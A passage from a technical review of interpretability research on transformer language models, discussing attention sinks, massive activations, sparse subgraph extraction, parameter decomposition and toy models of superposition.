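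Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average in texts of 64 tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then became more common. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them. Models trained on too little data overfitted and had no sinks.

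Sinks also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%, while the loss on held-out text rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.80. At 5.0, the sinks disappeared, but the model was much worse, with a loss of 5.24.

To test whether softmax is responsible, Gu and colleagues replaced it with sigmoid attention:

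aᵢⱼ = σ(sᵢⱼ)

With sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score, and the weights don't have to sum to one. If 100 tokens all have a score of −8, softmax gives each of them 1% of the attention, while sigmoid gives each about 0.03%, for a total of 3.4%. A head therefore doesn't need a sink to have almost no effect. Models with sigmoid attention developed no sinks at sizes up to 1 billion parameters.

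This result strongly supports the do-nothing explanation, although the change also removes all competition between tokens for attention, which may matter in other ways. Gu and colleagues say only that sinks stem "at least partially" from softmax. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention. It measures the first token's share per channel rather than per attention head, so this may be a different phenomenon.

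Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a much larger scale. Their baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, trained on DCLM, a large collection of web text. For each variant they report perplexity, the largest activation and the share of sink heads. They use the 30% threshold to identify sink heads, but allow the sink to be any token in the first half of a 64-token text. The baseline has a perplexity of 10.1, a largest activation of 3,818 and 46.0% sink heads.

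Doubling the training text lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the share of sink heads to 63.3%, while the largest activation halved to 1,848. Training without weight decay more than tripled the largest activation to 12,275, yet only 33.8% of heads had sinks. So the size of the largest activation and the share of sink heads can change in opposite directions.

In one of their runs, keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up instead of lowering it raised the share of sink heads to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7. This contradicts their claim that the share of sink heads is a robust proxy for how well the optimization went. The weight decay results of Gu and colleagues don't fit the claim either.

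### Giving heads an explicit gate

If sinks serve as gates, a model with real gates shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a gate on the attention output:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(W x)

Here o is the output of a head, x is the current token's normalised vector and W is a trained matrix. The gate values depend on the current token, and many are close to zero. Neither a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters nor the mixture-of-experts models had attention sinks after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

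The gated models also performed better, which Qiu and colleagues attribute partly to the nonlinearity that the gate adds. In a standard attention block, the value matrix and the output matrix follow each other directly, so together they amount to a single linear map of limited rank. A gate between them makes the map nonlinear and lets the block compute more. The better performance therefore doesn't show that sinks are harmful.

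Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in their 7-billion-parameter model, which lets us check what the gate needs to do.

| Gate on the attention output | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel, computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
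| One for all heads, computed from the current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, constant | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Computed from the position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Computed from the token's embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The results closely match the formula for g. A sink sets a separate g for each head and adjusts it to the context, and only gates that can do both replace most of the sinks. A constant gate can't adjust to the context, and a shared gate can't turn off one head while leaving another on. The paper says the first two kinds of gate eliminate sinks entirely, but about one head in twenty still has one.

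The over-mixing explanation predicts the same outcome. A gate that shrinks a head's output also reduces how much information spreads between tokens, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Large values without sinks, and sinks without large values

Gates that respond to the text remove both phenomena. Shangwen Sun and colleagues separated them by changing the normalization. In sandwich normalization, a second RMSNorm rescales each block's output before it enters the residual stream, which makes it hard for any block to write a value in the thousands. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately into a limited range. One huge entry then doesn't shrink the others, so it can't make the token's vector nearly constant.

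| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward blocks with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Feed-forward blocks with a single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
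| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The DynamicTanh model has more sink heads than the baseline, but its largest activation is 25 times smaller. It still uses the first token as a fixed reference point but singles it out in some other way. Sinks therefore do not require massive activations. Only the value of 92 is certainly too small to count as massive under the definition of Mingjie Sun and colleagues, so some of the other reduced values may still qualify.

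The lower rows show that the SwiGLU amplifier, which produces the large values in Llama 2 7B, is only one way to get them. Models with linear blocks or attention alone also develop large values, but these build up gradually over several layers and stay smaller.

Changing the context length could reduce attention sinks without reducing the largest activation. In the baseline, predictions at every position from 1 to 4,096 counted towards the loss. When only positions from 1,024 onward counted, perplexity stayed at 10.1 and the share of heads with sinks fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. With positions 2,048 to 6,144, perplexity was 10.0 and 5.8% of heads had sinks. But shortening the longest context to 256 tokens left sinks almost as common as before.

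Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks come from training on short contexts, where attending to the first token is an easy way to reduce the influence of distant text. If so, it is puzzling that sinks vanish in long contexts, since a token at position 3,000 has far more distant text to ignore than one at position 30.

The do-nothing explanation may fit this result better. The average of n unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.45 for 5 vectors and 0.018 for 3,000. Late in a long text, a head can keep its output near zero by spreading its attention evenly. Near the start, it has too few vectors to average, so it needs a sink. This is speculation, and it assumes the value vectors have little in common.

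The sink measurements add to the uncertainty because they used 64-token texts for every model, including those whose first 1,024 or 2,048 predictions never counted in training. In those models, the fall in sink heads was therefore measured at positions where the model never had to predict well. It doesn't directly show how these heads behave thousands of tokens into a text.

### Head size

A sink needs a key that stands apart from all other keys, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues expected such a key to be harder to form when keys have few dimensions. They trained models with 32 heads per layer and varied the number of dimensions in the query and key vectors.

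| Head dimension | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Smaller heads also give the attention blocks less total capacity, which could explain the worse perplexity. Another model, trained with 512 heads of dimension 8 to hold total capacity fixed, had 11.0% sink heads and a perplexity of 10.7. So head size affects sinks even at equal capacity, but unlike the gate, small heads make the model worse. It isn't clear from these results whether the model is worse because it lacks sinks or because small heads are also bad at finding relevant tokens.

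### Why the sink falls on the first token

All of these models have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, traced the first token's special role to this mask by manipulating five pretrained models without retraining them. RoPE is the rotation that encodes position in most current models. When the team gave the first token's keys the rotation of a random later position, sinks were about as common as before.

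They then took the 16th token of each text and forced it to attend only to itself, as the first token always must.

| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, unchanged | When token 16 attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The token also developed massive activations. Applying the change only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the effect, while applying it only in middle or late layers had almost no effect. This fits the finding that early blocks produce the large values.

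Kiya and colleagues suspected that massive activations depend on a token receiving an unmixed value vector, not on self-attention itself. In a text that repeats a single word, every token has the same value vector, so averaging them changes nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, every token of such a text developed massive activations, even though attention was spread over all of them. Placing a different word near the start mostly confined the effect to the tokens before it. The pattern was clear in three models, weaker in Mistral and barely present in Pythia.

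These experiments show that existing models turn an unmixed token into a sink, but training experiments show that sinks can also form on tokens that receive mixed values. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which the first five tokens could all attend to each other, and sinks appeared among those five. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found the same in two-layer attention networks without position encoding. With a causal mask, the sink formed on the first token. When every token could attend to a prefix of two, four or six tokens, sinks formed on all the tokens in the prefix.

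*Attention Needs to Focus*, also from 2026, reports training models with a fixed marker at the same position in every text. A marker near the beginning took over as the sink, but one about 16 tokens in did not. Together, the training results suggest that a sink forms on a token that nearly all others can attend to and that the model can easily recognise. An unmixed value would be one way to recognise it.

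GPT-2 seems to form its attention sink by a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) attributes the model's first-token sink to an interaction involving a trained query bias and the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position encoding. Llama models have neither query biases nor GPT-2's kind of position encoding, so they can't form sinks this way.

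### Why training would produce such large values

RMSNorm removes the length of a vector before each block reads it, so it is odd that training should make a few values thousands of times larger than the rest. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, in which training works out how each activation should change to reduce the loss. For the value vector of a token s, this gradient is

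∇L(vₛ) = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at the head's weighted sum of values for token t, and aₜₛ is the attention that t pays to s. If 1,000 tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and their gradients all agree, its value vector receives 500 times the gradient of one token. A token that gets 0.1% from each of them receives as much as one. If the gradients are unrelated, both sums are much smaller, but their ratio is still 500. Chen and Yao call the concentration on the first token a gradient sink.

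RMSNorm divides the gradient by roughly the typical size of the vector it normalises. Its effect has the upper bound

‖J(x)‖ ≤ max |γ| / rms(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives, γ contains the trained scales and rms(x) is the root-mean-square of the entries. A vector 1,000 times longer thus receives about a thousandth of the gradient through that block. In Chen and Yao's account, massive activations develop because they dampen the excess gradient that the sink attracts.

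They tested this in Llama-style models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, trained on C4, a collection of web text. Gradients for the first token's value vectors were far larger than for other tokens, and RMSNorm shrank them almost exactly in inverse proportion to the length of its input. They then trained models with V-scale, which shortens small value vectors:

v′ = v · r / (r + C), with r = ‖v‖²

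The vector keeps 99% of its length if r is 100 times C, but only 1% if r is a hundredth of C, as for a sink token with a very small value. The gradient for such a token also falls to 1–3% of its former size, depending on the direction. Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so V-scale doesn't change them directly.

As predicted, the V-scale models still had strong sinks, but the first token's vector was clearly shorter than in the baseline. They also had slightly lower loss on held-out text.

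However, V-scale also changes the forward pass, so another explanation is possible. V-scale makes it easier for a sink to contribute nothing, so a model may have less need for large values that fix the sink's content. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) supports this explanation. The paper reports that when massive activations were completely suppressed, sinks could return once the sink token's value vector was removed.

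According to this paper, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. A sink whose vector is nearly constant after normalization can only add the same thing to every token that attends to it, rather than spreading distinctive content of its own.

The paper also says that gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. In the two training experiments above, however, gates that respond to the current vector removed nearly all sinks. The results may differ because the gates were of different kinds.

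Some results from Shangwen Sun and colleagues also fit poorly with a simple version of the gradient account. If sinks cause large values, fewer sinks should mean smaller values, but training only on long contexts produced far fewer sinks and values ten times larger. This doesn't refute the account, because the short test texts may have missed sinks later in the context. The account also leaves a step unexplained, since the training objective doesn't directly reward small gradients. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why large values are useful once a gradient sink exists, but not how the two develop throughout training.

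### Dependence and necessity

Llama 2 7B has infinite perplexity when its massive activations are set to zero, yet the retrained models do as well without them. These findings answer different questions. A trained model with weights θ depends on a part if removing it raises the loss:

L(θ without the part) > L(θ)

A part is necessary if even the best model built without it does worse than the best model built with it:

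min L(θ′), over models without the part > min L(θ), over models with it

In Llama 2 7B, the weights of nearly 30 layers were trained on a stream that contains the large values, so removing those values gives the layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The model with sandwich normalization was trained under different conditions, so its weights don't depend on the large values. Its perplexity of 9.8 is slightly better than the baseline's.

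The same distinction applies to sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* concludes from its masking experiments that eliminating sinks completely is suboptimal. The models in those experiments had already developed sinks during pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained with gates from the start.

A single retrained model that works without a feature can show that the feature is unnecessary, but the model may still meet the same need in another way. The gated models, for example, work without sinks, but each of their heads can still reduce its output, and that ability may be essential. A clean test would require a model that has neither sinks nor any substitute for them and is otherwise as capable. The models with very small heads come closest, but they differ in too many other ways.

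### Which explanations fit together

The do-nothing and over-mixing accounts mostly describe the same behavior at different scales. When a head adds little to a token, that token also takes in less from the other tokens. The accounts differ on why this helps. Silencing irrelevant heads should be useful even in a shallow network, whereas the danger of vectors becoming too similar grows with depth. The sinks in two-layer networks therefore favor the do-nothing account, though those networks are very different from language models.

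The short-range account is compatible with both if it means that sinks reduce the effect of heads that attend over long distances. The main evidence for it as an explanation of why sinks exist is the context-length experiment, whose results could be explained in other ways.

The implicit-parameter account describes how a model uses massive activations, so it doesn't compete with the others. The stronger claim that models need these constants conflicts with the fact that several designs perform equally well without them. The gradient account and the earlier tracing work can both be right, even though they seem to put cause and effect in opposite orders. In a trained model, large values can produce the sinks on every new text, even if sinks first made large values useful during training.

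### How far small training runs can be trusted

The most informative training runs are still small. Shangwen Sun and colleagues give their training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. They say the original Llama models were trained on substantially more in any case. They report one figure per setting without error margins, so a perplexity difference of 0.1 could be chance. Sinks also became much more common when they doubled the training text, so a disadvantage of doing without sinks could appear with longer training.

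Their claim that either phenomenon can be suppressed without harm is based on perplexity, which can miss serious failures like DeepSeek-R1's when its super experts are removed. Gates and new kinds of normalization need similar tests on long reasoning and on finding facts in long texts.

The evidence on gates is stronger because Qiu and colleagues trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, though their dense model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Developers have also begun to build such changes into large models. Kiya and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as recent designs that reflect the effort to reduce sinks and massive activations. Outsiders can't check whether sinks occur in leading models whose designs are unpublished.

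## Finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces its output

In subgraph extraction, researchers keep a small part of a trained model, set everything else to zero, and check how close the output stays to the full model's. Ablation studies instead remove a small part and keep the rest. Corentin Kervadec, Iuliia Lysova, Marco Baroni and Gemma Boleda used subgraph extraction in two 2026 papers and reached opposite conclusions. In January, they concluded in *Sparse or Dense?* that language models generally compute densely. In May, they and Iuri Macocco found pervasive sparsity. The May paper doesn't cite the January one or explain the difference.

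### Tracing back from the prediction

Both papers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are token states. Each node's vector is the sum of its incoming edges. A residual edge carries the token's previous vector forward, an attention edge carries what one head adds from one source token, and an MLP edge carries the output of an entire feed-forward block. Deleting an edge removes its term from the sum.

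The search for a small subgraph starts at the last token's final vector, which determines the prediction, and works backwards. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed this search as a fast way to find the parts of a model that matter for a prediction. If a node's vector is y = z₁ + … + zₘ, they score each incoming vector by its closeness to the sum:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

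importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The algorithm keeps every edge whose importance is above a threshold, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats. Because it runs the model only once, it took 5 seconds on a task that took an established intervention-based method 8 minutes.

The January paper kept this search but changed the score, because closeness to the sum turned out to be a poor guide to which edges reproduce the output. Its procedure is:

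1. Run the full model on a text and record the vector v that each edge carries.
2. Score each edge by its size, ‖v‖₁.
3. Choose a threshold τ. Keep every edge into the last token's final vector that scores at least τ, then do the same at each node that a kept edge comes from.
4. Run the model again with all other edges set to zero, and compare the two predictions.

A higher τ gives a smaller trace. In May, the researchers changed both the score and the search:

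1. Run the full model and record the vectors as before.
2. Score each edge by its share of the total size entering its node, ‖vₑ‖₁ / Σ ‖vₑ′‖₁.
3. Choose a budget of s edges, and list all edges into the last token's final vector as candidates.
4. Move the candidate with the highest score into the trace. If it comes from a new node, add the edges entering that node to the candidates.
5. Repeat step 4 until the trace has s edges, then set all other edges to zero and compare the predictions.

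Both papers measure the error as the total variation distance between the full model's probabilities P and the trace's probabilities P̂, summed over the vocabulary:

δ = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. Suppose the full model gives three words probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while the trace gives the first word 100%. Both rank the same word first, but the distance is ½ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6, so a trace can get the most likely word right and still match the model's probabilities poorly.

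The papers also report how much of the leading probability mass a trace recovers. This mass belongs to the most likely tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to a target such as 20%.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an edge | size | share of the total size entering its node |
| Search | all reachable edges above a threshold | best available edge until the budget runs out |
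| Settings per text | 15 thresholds | 26 sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of edges |
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Texts | 5,000, averaging 20 words | 5,000, averaging 40 words |
| Error as the trace grows | falls roughly in a straight line | falls steeply up to about 1% of edges, then slowly |

In January, traces of OLMo2-7B with 30% of the edges recovered at most the top 20% of the probability mass, which is little more than the top prediction. In May, 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the top token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the mass. The models traced in May included OLMo2-7B, so a different choice of models doesn't explain the difference in results.

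The figure of 40% to 60% is less demanding than it sounds when a model is confident. If one word has a probability of 60%, that word alone makes up the top 1%, 20% and 60%, so a trace can meet all three targets by getting that word right.

### Why the answers differ

A successful trace proves that a subgraph of its size is sufficient for that text, but a failed trace doesn't prove that every subgraph of that size is insufficient, because a different selection might have worked. The May result therefore overrides the January one on whether small sufficient subgraphs exist. *Sparse or Dense?* lists its dependence on the selection method as a limitation and notes that a better way of choosing edges could lead to lower density.

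The longer texts in May don't explain the difference either. If 20 words are about 25 tokens and 40 words about 50, the graph for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 326,000 edges for the shorter text and 1.27 million for the longer one. The January trace, with 30% of the edges, would contain about 98,000, and the May trace, with 1%, about 13,000, so the May trace would also be smaller in absolute terms, even though its text is twice as long.

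The new search order cannot be responsible either, because both searches build the same traces from a given set of scores. Best-first search takes every edge it can reach that scores at least τ before it takes any edge below τ. When it takes its first edge below τ, it has already collected exactly the edges that the threshold search would keep. Best-first search mainly gives researchers control over the size of the trace.

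The remaining choice is how to score each edge. Suppose one node early in the network receives vectors of size 0.5, 0.03 and 0.02 along three edges, and one near the end receives vectors of size 50, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 1 on raw size, the search keeps all three late edges and none of the early ones. Dividing each size by the total at its node gives both sets the same scores, 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04, so the search keeps the dominant edge at both nodes first. Token vectors tend to grow towards the end of a network, so a raw threshold probably fills much of the trace with minor late edges.

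This explanation is plausible but untested. Kervadec and colleagues compared their score with four others and with random scores, but not with the raw size used in January. They found that measures based on size beat those based on direction. Ferrando and Voita's original score was normalised at each node, so the January paper had dropped a step that the May paper restored.

### What 0.1% of the graph contains

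Edges are very unequal, so a trace with 0.1% of the edges isn't necessarily a thousandth of the model. Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 edges for 100 tokens and 32 layers of 32 heads, and their count is easy to reconstruct. In the last layer, only the last token affects the prediction, so 31 × 100 + 1 = 3,101 updates of a token's vector can matter. Each update involves one MLP edge and two residual edges.

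Each head connects every token to itself and to all earlier tokens, so a full layer has 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 161,600 attention edges. The last layer has 3,200, counting only those for the last token. The total is 31 × 161,600 + 3,200 = 5,012,800 edges.

In Qwen3-14B-Base, a trace with 0.1% of the edges consisted of about 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges. The table applies these shares to the 100-token graph. The calculation is only illustrative because Qwen3-14B-Base has more layers and the study used shorter texts.

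| Kind of edge | Full graph | Trace with 0.1% of edges | Share of that kind in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5,012,800 | 2,511 | 0.05% |
| Residual | 6,202 | 1,507 | 24% |
| MLP | 3,101 | 1,004 | 32% |
| All | 5,022,103 | 5,022 | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, the trace would perform about a third of all feed-forward computation. It could use far more than a third of the feed-forward weights, because each block applies the same weights to every token, and a single MLP edge in each layer is enough to involve all of them. In Llama 7B, feed-forward blocks hold about 135 million of the 202 million weights in each layer. A trace containing 0.1% of the graph can therefore use much more than 0.1% of the parameters and arithmetic.

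Deleting an attention edge also removes only part of the computation behind it, because the researchers set edges to zero after softmax, when the remaining attention weights already depend on the scores of all the tokens. Removing edges before softmax, which lets the remaining weights adjust, gave consistent results.

A percentage measured on 40-word texts is also a poor guide to long documents, because the number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the text's length, while the numbers of MLP and residual edges grow in proportion to it. For 50 tokens, by the same calculation, the trace would include only 16% of the MLP edges. For 1,000 tokens, 0.1% of the graph would be about 497,000 edges, more than five times as many as all MLP and residual edges combined.

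### The core and the refinement

Kervadec and colleagues divide the growth of a trace into phases. Traces with less than 0.01% of the edges come almost entirely from the last layers and reproduce the output poorly. In the "construction phase", from about 0.01% to 1%, the error drops steeply. They identify a "minimal core" at around 0.1%. In Qwen3-14B-Base, 80% of this core's edges come from early and early-middle layers. In the "refinement phase", beyond 1%, the trace gains more edges from later layers and more attention edges, and the error falls slowly.

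Some of these results follow from the method. A path from a token's embedding to the final vector needs two edges per layer, or 64 in a 32-layer model. For a 50-token text, the smallest trace in the study, with 0.001% of the edges, would have about 13. That is too few to reach the embeddings, so its prediction can't depend on the text. Because the search starts at the last layer, such a trace has to consist of late layers. The construction phase begins soon after the trace has enough edges for a complete path.

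The mix of edge types partly reflects how edges are scored. An MLP edge splits a node's score with a single residual edge, while an attention edge may split it with more than a thousand others. Even if attention as a whole contributed as much as the MLP, each attention edge would score far lower. Ferrando and Voita pointed out that feed-forward blocks score higher because the method doesn't divide them further. The mix also changes as the trace grows, because once it includes all of the few thousand MLP and residual edges, it can add only attention edges.

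The choice of edges still matters, because the traces had lower error at every size than a random baseline that takes residual and MLP edges first. The researchers also deleted the trace's MLP and attention edges while keeping the rest of the network. This had little effect for traces below 0.01% but caused very high error above that size. The trace therefore contains parts that the model relies on, although zeroing so many edges at once can itself cause damage.

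The core is similar from text to text. In one of the Qwen models, the 20% of components that appeared most often accounted for 80% of the edges in the traces. A component here is a particular head, feed-forward block or residual connection. For random pairs of texts, about half of the components that appeared in either trace appeared in both. If each trace contained 300 components, for example, they would share about 200. But two traces can include the same head connecting different tokens, so their edges may overlap less than their components.

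Once a trace recovers the top 10% of the probability mass, its size grows exponentially with the share recovered, so each further 10 percentage points multiplies the required size by about the same factor. Kervadec and colleagues take this as a sign that many fairly independent paths each add a little to the rest of the distribution.

The January paper questions whether sparse circuits can explain language models at all. The May paper recommends 0.1% of the graph as the smallest scale at which a subgraph is basically faithful, though it says better methods might find smaller faithful subgraphs. Both papers warn against judging a subgraph only by whether it predicts the right token.

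### Harder predictions need larger traces

To compare texts, both papers plot the error against the size of the trace and use the area under the curve as a measure of density:

ρ = ∫₀¹ δ(s) ds

If the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the trace grew, the density would be 0.5. The density is close to 0 when a tiny trace is enough to reproduce the output. In January, most texts had densities near the middle of the range. A passage about mathematics in economics that broke off after the word "Then" had a density of 0.8 in OLMo2-7B, perhaps because almost anything could follow.

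| Correlation | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the same texts in two models | 0.48 on average | 0.52 on average, from 0.26 to 0.71 |
| Density and the model's uncertainty | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.22 on average, from 0.04 to 0.37 |
| Density and frequency of the predicted token | not reported | −0.45 to −0.22 |

The agreement between models is the strongest of these results, and it suggests that density depends on the text as well as the model. Density's link with uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, is weak, with a correlation of 0.22 that accounts for about 5% of the variation. Part of this correlation may come from the error measure, because a trace has to match more probabilities when the full model spreads its prediction over many words.

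Rare words need larger traces. Kervadec and colleagues suggest this is because sparse traces capture shallow statistics, such as how common a word is. A damaged model may also default to common words, as Llama 7B did when it lost its super weight and predicted "the" instead of "cold". Such a model will sometimes match the full model's prediction by chance when that prediction is a common word.

The January researchers studied word frequency separately. They had five models continue 660 openings from novels, news and encyclopedia articles, and measured the density of each continuation. Rarer words again had higher density. However, when a word consisted of several tokens, the researchers used the highest value among them. Rare words tend to have more tokens, and the highest of three values is usually larger than a single one, so this choice tends to make rare words look denser. The May correlations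 don't have this problem because they concern single tokens.

In three of the five models, density also fell as the text grew longer. The researchers attribute this to the additional context making the next word easier to predict. But density depends on the trace's share of the graph, and longer texts have larger graphs, so density can fall even when prediction gets no easier. A prediction that needed 5,000 edges at both lengths would use 1.5% of the graph at 25 tokens and 0.4% at 50.

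It is also unclear which part of the curve the May correlations reflect. The paper describes the size axis as logarithmic, but its formula for the area uses a linear scale. On a linear scale, the part of the curve below 1% of the edges contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so the correlations would provide almost no information about the minimal core.

The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on how they choose the trace, that a large update isn't necessarily causally important, and that setting edges to zero can push a model into unnatural states. They tested only transformers on English text. Their method also gives high scores to two large updates that cancel each other, although the model would do as well without the pair.

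### Does only a small part of the weights matter?

Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, went further in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*. He said that on any run of a model "a very, very small percentage of the weights actually matter". He described this as widely understood and compared every model to a sparse mixture of experts.

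The May traces give this claim only limited support, because they show that few edges are enough for the top prediction, but those edges could involve most of the weights. Balsam connects his claim with parameter decomposition, which divides the weights into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies Goodfire's latest version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings.

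They write each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads one direction of its input, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are partly or fully removed.

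The final decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) were important for each token. Keeping only the important ones for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which is about 26% higher perplexity. The full model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. With a stricter cutoff for importance, the loss was 3.02.

The 2.1% figure also depends on the training objective, which rewards using few subcomponents. It doesn't mean that 98% of the individual weights are idle, because a single subcomponent can have a nonzero value in every entry of its matrix. Balsam's claim holds best if "weights" means subcomponents, and the evidence comes from a model far smaller than those in the Kervadec papers.

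Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that removing everything unimportant at once is too weak a test. Suppose one part raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing either alone shifts the score by 5. They therefore require that the output stay the same when any combination of unimportant parts is removed, and they search for the combinations that change it most.

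Subgraphs selected under the stricter test can be much larger. To predict a closing angle bracket in a short formula, the researchers found a graph of just 14 subcomponents that gave the right answer when they removed everything else, but failed completely when they chose the most damaging removals. A graph they selected under the stricter test, for predicting the same bracket two tokens earlier, had 162. In an announcement narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they wrote that their work casts some doubt on the subnetworks most other methods find.

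Their own decomposition only partly passes the stricter test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output's KL divergence from the full model's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the prediction had collapsed. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but how robust a faithful decomposition should be is an open question.

Kervadec and colleagues set all edges outside the trace to zero together, so their traces have passed only the weaker test. A trace may work partly because the deleted edges would have cancelled each other. But Kervadec and colleagues choose edges by size, without checking whether the resulting prediction is right, which makes accidental matches less likely than searching for a subset that reproduces the output.

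## Whether neurons or learned features are the sparser units

Kervadec and colleagues treat a whole feed-forward block as one edge, but most work on circuits uses much smaller units. Researchers mostly avoided using neurons as these units because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units. The main theory behind this choice comes from experiments on very small networks.

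### Storing five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. To recover that feature, the network measures how far h points in its direction, adds a bias and removes negative results. The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The loss is the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

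L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one case, there were five features and h had only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was present only 5% of the time and all were equally important, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Directions two corners apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. Number the features around the pentagon and suppose that only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the five readings before ReLU are

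(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which leaves a squared error of 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. Dropping a feature with a value of 1 gives a squared error of 1. If each of the five features appears alone once, the total squared error is therefore 0.95 with the pentagon and 3 when three features are dropped.

Without ReLU, the negative readings would also add to the error. The error would be 1.5 each time, or 7.5 in total, and dropping three features would be better. More generally, a linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

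The trained networks also reduced the remaining error by using a slightly negative bias and longer directions. For example, a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 recover a lone feature of value 1 almost perfectly. But they turn a lone feature of value 0.5 into 0.27, so the bias can't be too strong.

The arrangement fails when features coincide. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, the readings after ReLU are

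(0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0)

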